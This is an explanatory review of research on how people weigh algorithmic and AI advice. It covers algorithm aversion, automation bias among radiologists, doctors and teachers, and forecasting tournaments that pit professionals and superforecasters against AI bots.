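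The simple model forecast more accurately than the participants, whose errors were 15–29% larger in the business student task and 90–97% larger in the airline passenger task. But people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were still less willing to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model perform reduced people's confidence in it, while their confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after they saw their own larger errors.

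Inflated expectations probably help explain why people were less likely to bet on the model after seeing it forecast. In the largest of the five studies, people with no experience of the task guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right. Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared among people who still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. In that group, 63% of those who had not seen it forecast bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

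In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached an apparently opposite result. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average of those estimates. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. They showed the same preference when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers in the field had predicted the reverse.

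*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) found that people relied very little on machine forecasts, giving them an average weight of only 0.14. Unpaid volunteers answered geopolitical and economic questions for about seven months. Everyone saw a chart of past data, and half also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past. Nobody recorded a forecast before seeing the machine's, so the researchers inferred its influence by comparing the two halves.

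### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what the machine competed with, how good it was, and whether people had watched it fail.

| Experiment | Accuracy of the machine | Had people seen its errors? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Better than participants | Some had | Bet on it less often after seeing it forecast |
| Logg and colleagues, weight guesses | Same figure under both labels | No | Gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for people |
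| Abeliuk and colleagues | Similar to participants, varying by question | Yes, over months | Gave it a weight of 0.14 |
| Hanaki and colleagues, first experiment | Worst of three advisers | Not before the first purchase | Gave it a weight of 0.8, the same as analysts |
| Hanaki and colleagues, second experiment | Worse than analysts | Yes, every round | Gave it a weight of 0.6, less than analysts |

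Details of the earliest study resolve part of the conflict. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the algorithm-aversion experiments who had not seen the model forecast chose it more often than they chose a human. People start out favouring algorithms, then rely on them less after seeing them make mistakes. The Osaka results fit this sequence, but they don't prove that people judge machines unfairly, because the algorithm in that study was the worse adviser and deserved less weight.

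Results also depend on whether the algorithm is compared with another adviser or with the participant's own judgement. People tend to give anyone's advice less weight than their own opinion, so a study that compares a machine's advice with the participant's own view will find resistance even if the participant would resist a human adviser just as much. Comparing responses to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from a person or from an algorithm removes this effect. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

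An all-or-nothing choice also hides partial trust, because someone who would move 40% of the way towards a model's forecast may still bet on their own if they have to pick one. The Osaka weights are likely to overstate trust, because they include only people who bought the advice, and earlier research that Logg and colleagues cite found that paying for advice makes people use it more.

Whether any of these weights is a mistake depends on how accurate the advice was. The weight of 0.14 was low, but the ARIMA forecasts were sometimes worse than the volunteers' own. In simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues, giving the machine more weight because of its past record improved accuracy where the machine was good and reduced it by a similar amount where it was bad. The students in Osaka gave far more weight to a machine whose forecasts warranted less. In the weight-guessing task, people relied too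 little on a nearly perfect figure under either label.

The machine advice in these four studies came from narrow models or simple averages, and people may respond differently to a fluent chatbot. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) found that students estimating how much of a news article a human had written relied more on GPT-4 than on fellow students. Whether the students relied more on GPT-4 than on language experts changed between rounds of the experiment, perhaps because opinions of AI were changing at the time.

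The evidence on whether experts use algorithmic advice well is mixed. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public and found that the professionals relied less on algorithmic advice, which made them less accurate. Among the geopolitical volunteers, the better forecasters gave the machine more weight than the weaker ones did, and were better at giving it more weight on the questions where it was accurate. Logg and colleagues defined experts by occupation, whereas the volunteers were judged by their accuracy on 126 other questions. Knowing when to trust a machine may be more closely associated with a good forecasting record than with professional experience, though neither study tested the two against each other.

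## Experiments with professionals on other judgement tasks

Most controlled evidence on how experts use AI comes from outside forecasting, especially from medicine. Researchers can score a radiologist's reading of an old scan immediately, but they must wait a year to score a forecast of next year's inflation. Many of these experiments also use working professionals, and some score the AI alone, which shows whether the expert improved on it.

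### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but scored 0.23 below the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

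*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of it when the AI outperformed people. One would expect this if people give advice too little weight, since doing so does little harm when the adviser is worse than they are and a lot when it is better.

According to the summary of the results in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI combinations lost accuracy on average in tasks that ended in a decision, such as a diagnosis, and gained in tasks that involved creating content. Choosing a probability is a decision in this sense, while writing the research note that explains it is closer to creating content, so an analyst might gain from AI on the note but lose accuracy on the probability.

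*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by Vaccaro and colleagues, suggests that newer AI has not ended the losses. Their earlier work had left this open, because it found no overall effect among experiments from 2022 and 2023. In the update, people with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The margin of error on the second figure runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so the loss has not clearly grown either. Only 171 comparisons went into that figure, because most experiments did not score the AI on its own. The true loss may also be a little smaller, because picking the better of person and AI after seeing their scores partly rewards luck.

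Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular way of working. The individual trials give a better idea of what goes wrong.

### Radiologists with a more accurate machine

Agarwal and colleagues tested their model of double counting on 227 professional radiologists. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019 and trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each of several conditions. The radiologists read X-rays with no other information, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

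By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

Accuracy did not improve on average because gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability that a condition was present, and made radiologists' judgements worse when it gave a middling one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but reduced the accuracy of those who, on their own, were confident that the patient did not have the condition. An ideal combination of the two judgements would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists had something to add but did not combine it well with the AI's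 evidence.

Distrust does not explain well why the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They had studied 50 examples of its output before starting, and only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate. The researchers also offered some of them, chosen at random, a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people also gave an AI's evidence too little weight when the AI made a plain recommendation instead of stating a probability.

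### Doctors with language models

A language model can lay out its reasoning, which might make its advice easier to use well. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, some with access to GPT-4, a leading model at the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

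In two later trials summarised by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI CONSILIUM*, AI help improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the first trial, from 2025, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on treatment decisions but also slowed them down. In the second, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis whether doctors saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

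The largest gain was in a trial in Pakistan. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that its researchers tested 58 doctors, who averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional sources. The trials used different doctors and models, so it is impossible to be certain why this gain was so much larger than the two-point gain in Goh's trial. One likely reason is that the doctors in Pakistan scored much lower without AI and so had more room to improve.

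Those trials used the models' unaltered advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, in the summer of 2025, in which the researchers planted errors in the advice. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically, and they could choose whether to use GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. Half of them had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to a version that the researchers had made wrong in three of the cases.

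Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of them. The course evidently did not protect them from plausible errors, but they had no reason to expect an AI that was wrong half the time. Because every doctor in the trial had AI advice, the result does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

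### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

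| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70% right. The least experienced radiologists scored lower because they misread most of the images with bad suggestions and also departed from about a fifth of the good suggestions. Even the most experienced radiologists scored only slightly above 70%.

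Some of the drop from about 80% to 20% may be due to the images. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not compare these readings with readings done without AI, and the 12 images with wrong suggestions could have been harder to classify.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared how the same professionals read mammograms with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flagged. On the cancers Lunit missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with Lunit. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on those images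 when using Lunit.

The readers did improve, however, on the AI's false alarms. They correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women when working alone and 39% with the AI. The AI gave everything it flagged a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it.

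Both changes could also have occurred because the readers called back fewer women the second time, which would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy patients. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read unaided first. It also had only ten readers, and nearly half of the AI's outputs in the test set were wrong, far more than a screening clinic would tolerate. Even so, 14 years of experience did not keep the readers from missing cancers they had found six weeks earlier.

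### Whether an "AI" label matters

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked whether experts treat the same mistake differently when they think a machine made it. More than 1,300 Greek teachers each marked a student's answer in their own subject. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Each teacher saw a checklist of what was right and wrong in the answer and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The answer deserved either 8 or 2, so the suggested mark was always three points too low or too high. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

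When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave final marks 22% further from the correct one than teachers who thought it came from a human colleague. When the suggested mark was too high, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

The teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign that the machine was rigorous. Their ratings of its ability and responsibility statistically account for more than half of the effect. But the researchers couldn't assign those ratings at random, so some teachers may have rated the AI highly because they agreed with its mark. The teachers' general opinion of AI did not predict their behaviour. They described it as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but still deferred to it more when it was strict.

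Other studies have found no effect of the label. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, obtained a similar result with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an analyst described as either AI or human and could change their answer. They changed it about equally often in both cases, but nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that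 testing was still under way.

These results, together with the public's preference for algorithms in the experiments of Logg and colleagues, suggest that the label matters in some situations but usually has a modest effect. A description of how well the system has been tested may matter more, and it was the more sensible thing for the cadets to respond to.

### Whether expertise protects

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a sharper contrast among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 in 30 readings, down from 19 in 30. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18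 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed 140 of the radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment and found large differences in how much the AI helped or harmed each one. But years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

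The two findings are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues measured how well people resist wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all advice, right and wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research in which experienced radiologists were also more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An expert who rejects all advice avoids the AI's errors but doesn't benefit when it is right, so the net effect of the advice may be the same as for a novice who accepts all of it.

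Yu and colleagues also found no reliable sign that weaker radiologists gain more from AI, a pattern that other researchers have often reported. Chance may explain part of that pattern. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases through bad luck will probably do better on a second attempt even without AI, so the improvement looks like a benefit of AI. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

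Kahn and colleagues compared their cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and done the same aircraft task. On the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the times they received it, and the comparison group about 18%.

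Kahn and colleagues credit the academy's training, but the evidence is weak. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, although the adjusted estimate accounts for this. Cadets are students, so the comparison is weak evidence about officers with years of service.

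The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This probably overstates the problem. They counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the number of trials in the analysis suggests that people whose first answer already matched the advice were counted as rejecting it. The advice was also right only half the time, no better than chance with two possible answers, so anyone who could identify the aircraft unaided could reasonably have ignored it.

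Knowing about AI seems to protect people less than being good at the task. The doctors with 20 hours of training still followed planted errors. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the teachers who were younger, more highly qualified or more confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Even in the West Point data, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether people followed wrong advice once the researchers allowed for the difference between cadets and the public.

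Experts who can reach a sound answer unaided are therefore partly protected. This protection is unreliable, since the long-serving NHS readers had found most of the cancers themselves and then missed many of them with the AI.

### Whether wrong advice harms more than right advice helps

The most direct evidence comes from the ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues. AI advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points on cases where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, people gained about 3 points overall. On these figures, the advice would lower accuracy overall only if the AI were wrong more than half the time.

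Many of those participants were members of the public, and the balance can be much worse for specialists. Taib's readers lost 32 points on the cancers that the AI missed. Counting all answers equally also ignores the fact that a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall. An adviser can therefore improve average accuracy while increasing the most harmful errors.

In Taib's experiment, readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer, but its false alarms did no harm. A false alarm draws the reader's attention to a specific spot, where they can disagree with the AI, while a miss gives them no prompt to look harder. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit also missed events that their aid failed to announce, but they followed its wrong instructions too, so missed warnings are not always more harmful than wrong advice.

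The harm also depends on how the AI has performed before. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Similarly, in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters checked less when their AI was better. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but experts are more likely to miss each one.

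### From scans to forecasts

In most of these experiments, the participants could have caught the error by checking what was in front of them. The teachers had a checklist, the cadets could usually see the wing and tail, and the radiologists had the scan. An economist who receives a 70% forecast of a rate cut cannot look up whether 70% is right and can check only its inputs, such as the date of a speech or how often the bank has cut rates in similar conditions. Errors should therefore be harder to catch in forecasting than in these experiments.

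Errors are also harder to identify in forecasting, since a 70% forecast of an event that fails to happen may have been exactly right. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues comes closest to forecasting, because both the AI and the radiologists gave probabilities. The AI did harm when its predictions were uncertain, and organisations often bring expert forecasters questions for which any honest answer is a probability near the middle of the range.

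Slow feedback is another reason to expect worse results in forecasting. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data of Vaccaro and colleagues and suggests that people and AI do better together when people learn the outcomes and the AI explains its output. A forecaster may wait months to learn an outcome that a radiologist in an experiment can learn within seconds.

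Professionals can miss an AI's error even when feedback is quick. DHInsights reports an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI had classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors failed to notice, even though they saw evidence that their patients had not healed. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. Forecasters have to learn from rarer and noisier outcomes than these doctors did.

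Private information should be similarly valuable in forecasting. The clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy when a more accurate AI did not, and a planner's knowledge of an unannounced promotion could improve a sales forecast in the same way. Forecasters can also return to the same question every week until it resolves, while a radiologist usually signs off a scan once. Each new piece of evidence gives forecasters another chance to notice that the AI's number makes no sense, an advantage that none of these experiments tested.

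## Tournaments that score people, AI systems and combinations of the two

In a forecasting tournament, many people or AI systems answer the same questions about future events with probabilities, which the organisers score once the outcomes are known. They set a deadline for each question and say in advance what will count as a yes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives an example from summer 2026, the question of whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the MV Hondius.

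Testing on unresolved questions matters more for AI than for people, because a language model may have been trained on the answer to any question about the past. Spiro gave three models 568 questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. On 27% of them, all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%, and Spiro flagged these as probable leaks from the training data. Some may just have been easy, and it is hard to separate memory from skill afterwards. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, therefore tests AI on unresolved questions, whose answers cannot be in the training data, but the results arrive months after the forecasts, by which time developers have often released better models.

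### Professionals against bots

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, with a team of the ten AI forecasting systems, or bots, that scored best on other questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The bots' score on each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave the outcome 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

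| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores. The summer gap is equivalent to the bots giving 49.9% to outcomes that the professionals gave 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). A season has too few questions to detect a small difference, so the teams may not be equally good. But AI caught up sooner than Metaculus expected. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, and by summer 2026 its tournament scores showed no detectable difference between the two teams.

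The best individual professionals still outperform the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Since the teams were level, combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals, possibly because the professionals could read each other's forecasts and comments, which would make their errors more alike.

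In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. People came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

A single cup is weak evidence about whether people or AI systems forecast better, because it has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Preseen then finished outside the top five in the summer. Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup also gives more points to those who stay close to the right answer for longest, which favours software that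 can update its forecasts at any hour.

### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It generates half of its questions, called "dataset" questions, automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best came from Cassi AI, which has a group of language models search for evidence and forecast, then uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system entered under its developer's name to rank above the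 superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison sets AI systems that keep improving against human scores from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier trials had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

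The human record is limited. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, while some AI systems had answered more than 3,000. Because people and AI systems answered different questions, the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty.

Superforecasters raised similar doubts in a survey by the institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. That is a fair warning about any single leading system, but it is less persuasive for dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Some of those entries came from the same developer, though, so they are not independent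 evidence.

The institute concedes much of this. It says the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. The institute's caveats do not address the complaint about working alone, but the Metaculus results partly do, because the bots matched professionals who were forecasting at the same time and could discuss each question.

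Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professionals won every season "by a large margin". That was true of most earlier seasons but not of spring 2026.

### Copying the market

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a probability of about 36%, so an AI could score well by repeating that probability. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

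Access to the market price clearly improves AI forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price, and scores them on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points. Dominus calculates a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9, so the models that saw it typically did slightly worse than the price alone.

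Of the 527 developers' entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was shown to be more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The test puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price forecasters saw.

But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. On their 57 questions, they beat the market by 0.017, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100. Cassi's best system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions. Each lead is statistically significant when tested alone, which is reasonable because other people had singled out these two forecasters before Dominus ran the tests. Copying the market may explain much of the leaderboard, but it is a poor explanation for why Cassi and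 the superforecasters performed about equally at the top, because both seem to have improved on the price by about the same amount.

Good Judgment's other evidence is a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage was tiny, because their Brier score was zero and a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.006. The Fed meets only about eight times a year, so the test covers very few decisions.

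Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a start-up, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from market prices. A system that only copied those prices could not have profited this way, though a few months of profit may be luck.

### When a person could improve a strong AI's forecast

None of these results shows whether a person and an AI do better together. But if the two are equally accurate and give different forecasts, averaging those forecasts is more accurate than relying on either alone. The Brier score of an average of two yes-or-no forecasts equals the average of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. If a professional forecasts 60% and an AI forecasts 80%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.01 better than the average of their separate scores.

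If a professional and an AI have the same Brier score over a set of questions, the average of their forecasts must score better than either one, unless they agree on every question. The gain may be small. If their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by only 0.0025.

In spring 2026, Metaculus's team of professionals beat its team of bots on 64% of questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins, which kept the average scores close. The teams' forecasts seem to differ in useful ways, and averaging them would probably have beaten both teams. Metaculus's main results compare the two teams but do not include a mixed one.

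### What machines added to a crowd

IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test combinations of people and machines. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the systems, SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 questions, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019. SAGE pooled human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to sources with better records.

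The machines were far weaker than today's AI. They were mainly standard statistical methods that extrapolated from past figures, and they could supply charts and forecasts for only 177 questions. More elaborate models did worse, partly because the organisers sometimes introduced new kinds of data with only a couple of hours' notice.

The researchers randomly assigned 547 participants to see past data alone, past data and a machine forecast, or a machine forecast they could adjust by changing the model's settings. Among skilled forecasters, those with machine forecasts were more accurate than those with only the data. The full system also beat a crowd that had no machine forecasts, and adding the machine forecasts to the pool improved its accuracy further. Pooling may have helped because it didn't depend on persuading people to use the machine forecasts. In the similar study by Abeliuk and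 colleagues, volunteers had given machine forecasts very little weight.

SAGE is good evidence that even a simple machine can improve a crowd's forecasts. But its machines had no usable answer to more than half of the questions, so it provides little evidence about whether people improve a strong AI's forecasts.

### What investors added to a strong AI

A tournament on new business ventures comes closer to testing this. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, would raise the most. The people and the models read the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names and the money raised so far. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all. The people were 346 managers,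 who made a few comparisons each, and three investors with business-school training, who each ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology.

The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Giving equal weight to Gemini and the best investor scored 0.67, below Gemini alone. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which a human check on a much stronger AI adds more noise than useful information.

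Equal weighting was bound to lower the score relative to Gemini's, but the published scores suggest that a smaller weight on the investor would not have helped much either. The combined score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the two rankings. At that correlation, the best weight on the investor is only about 5%, which would leave the score at 0.74. The investor had some skill, but Gemini's ranking already reflected almost all of it.

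This is a real failure of complementarity, but the conditions were unfavourable to people. The investors had no private information, could not research the projects and never saw the AI's reasoning. Thirty projects is also a small sample, and the researchers identified the best of about twenty models only after seeing the results. In a second sample of 26 projects, Gemini and the GPT-5 models were still among the best but scored lower.

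The managers did much better at picking the most successful projects. The five they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. This put the managers level with the better AI models. A company looking for a few exceptional investments might therefore value the managers' judgement despite their score of 0.19. However, one project raised over a third of all the money, so a single good guess could greatly improve the result.

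### People who forecast with AI in hand

In the venture tournament, people and AI worked separately. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) studied people using AI to answer questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet real money. Most participants either deferred to the model and so matched its accuracy, or used it to justify a guess they had already made and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with it and matched or beat the market.

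An average would have hidden these differences. But this was a pilot, and in any group some people will beat the market by luck. The result would be more convincing if the same people beat the market again on new questions.

Many of the best forecasters already work with AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI as another professional whose views help improve his own. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says top forecasters commonly use AI for research. If Metaculus's professionals do too, the "human" side of its comparison is already partly human-AI, and professionals without AI may be weaker than the scores suggest. Good Judgment says it always keeps people involved in work for clients and has not found language models equal to its superforecasters, but it admits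 that its sample is small.

The main public tournaments rank people and bots as separate entrants, so they don't show whether professionals improve on the AI they use. Any improvement would also have to justify the extra money and time. A superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

People can probably add the most where AI is still weak. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters sometimes apply probability incorrectly, miss connections that other forecasters would make, or cannot open web pages that people can read. A person could catch some of these mistakes.

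The type of question also matters. Conditional questions ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found, around late 2025, that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, though nobody had measured the current gap. Riviere believes that people also keep an edge on questions that take years to resolve, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

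### Many experts, few models

Consulting several AIs gives an organisation little protection against the mistakes of one. Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 among the three models, and removing the questions with probable leaks barely changed it. At that correlation, averaging the models' forecasts reduces the average squared error by only about 15%, whereas averaging three forecasters with unrelated errors would reduce it by two-thirds.

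Some of this overlap comes from the events themselves, because Spiro measures an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, and every forecaster faces the same surprises. Even two ideal forecasters who knew the true chance of every event would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a common fault.

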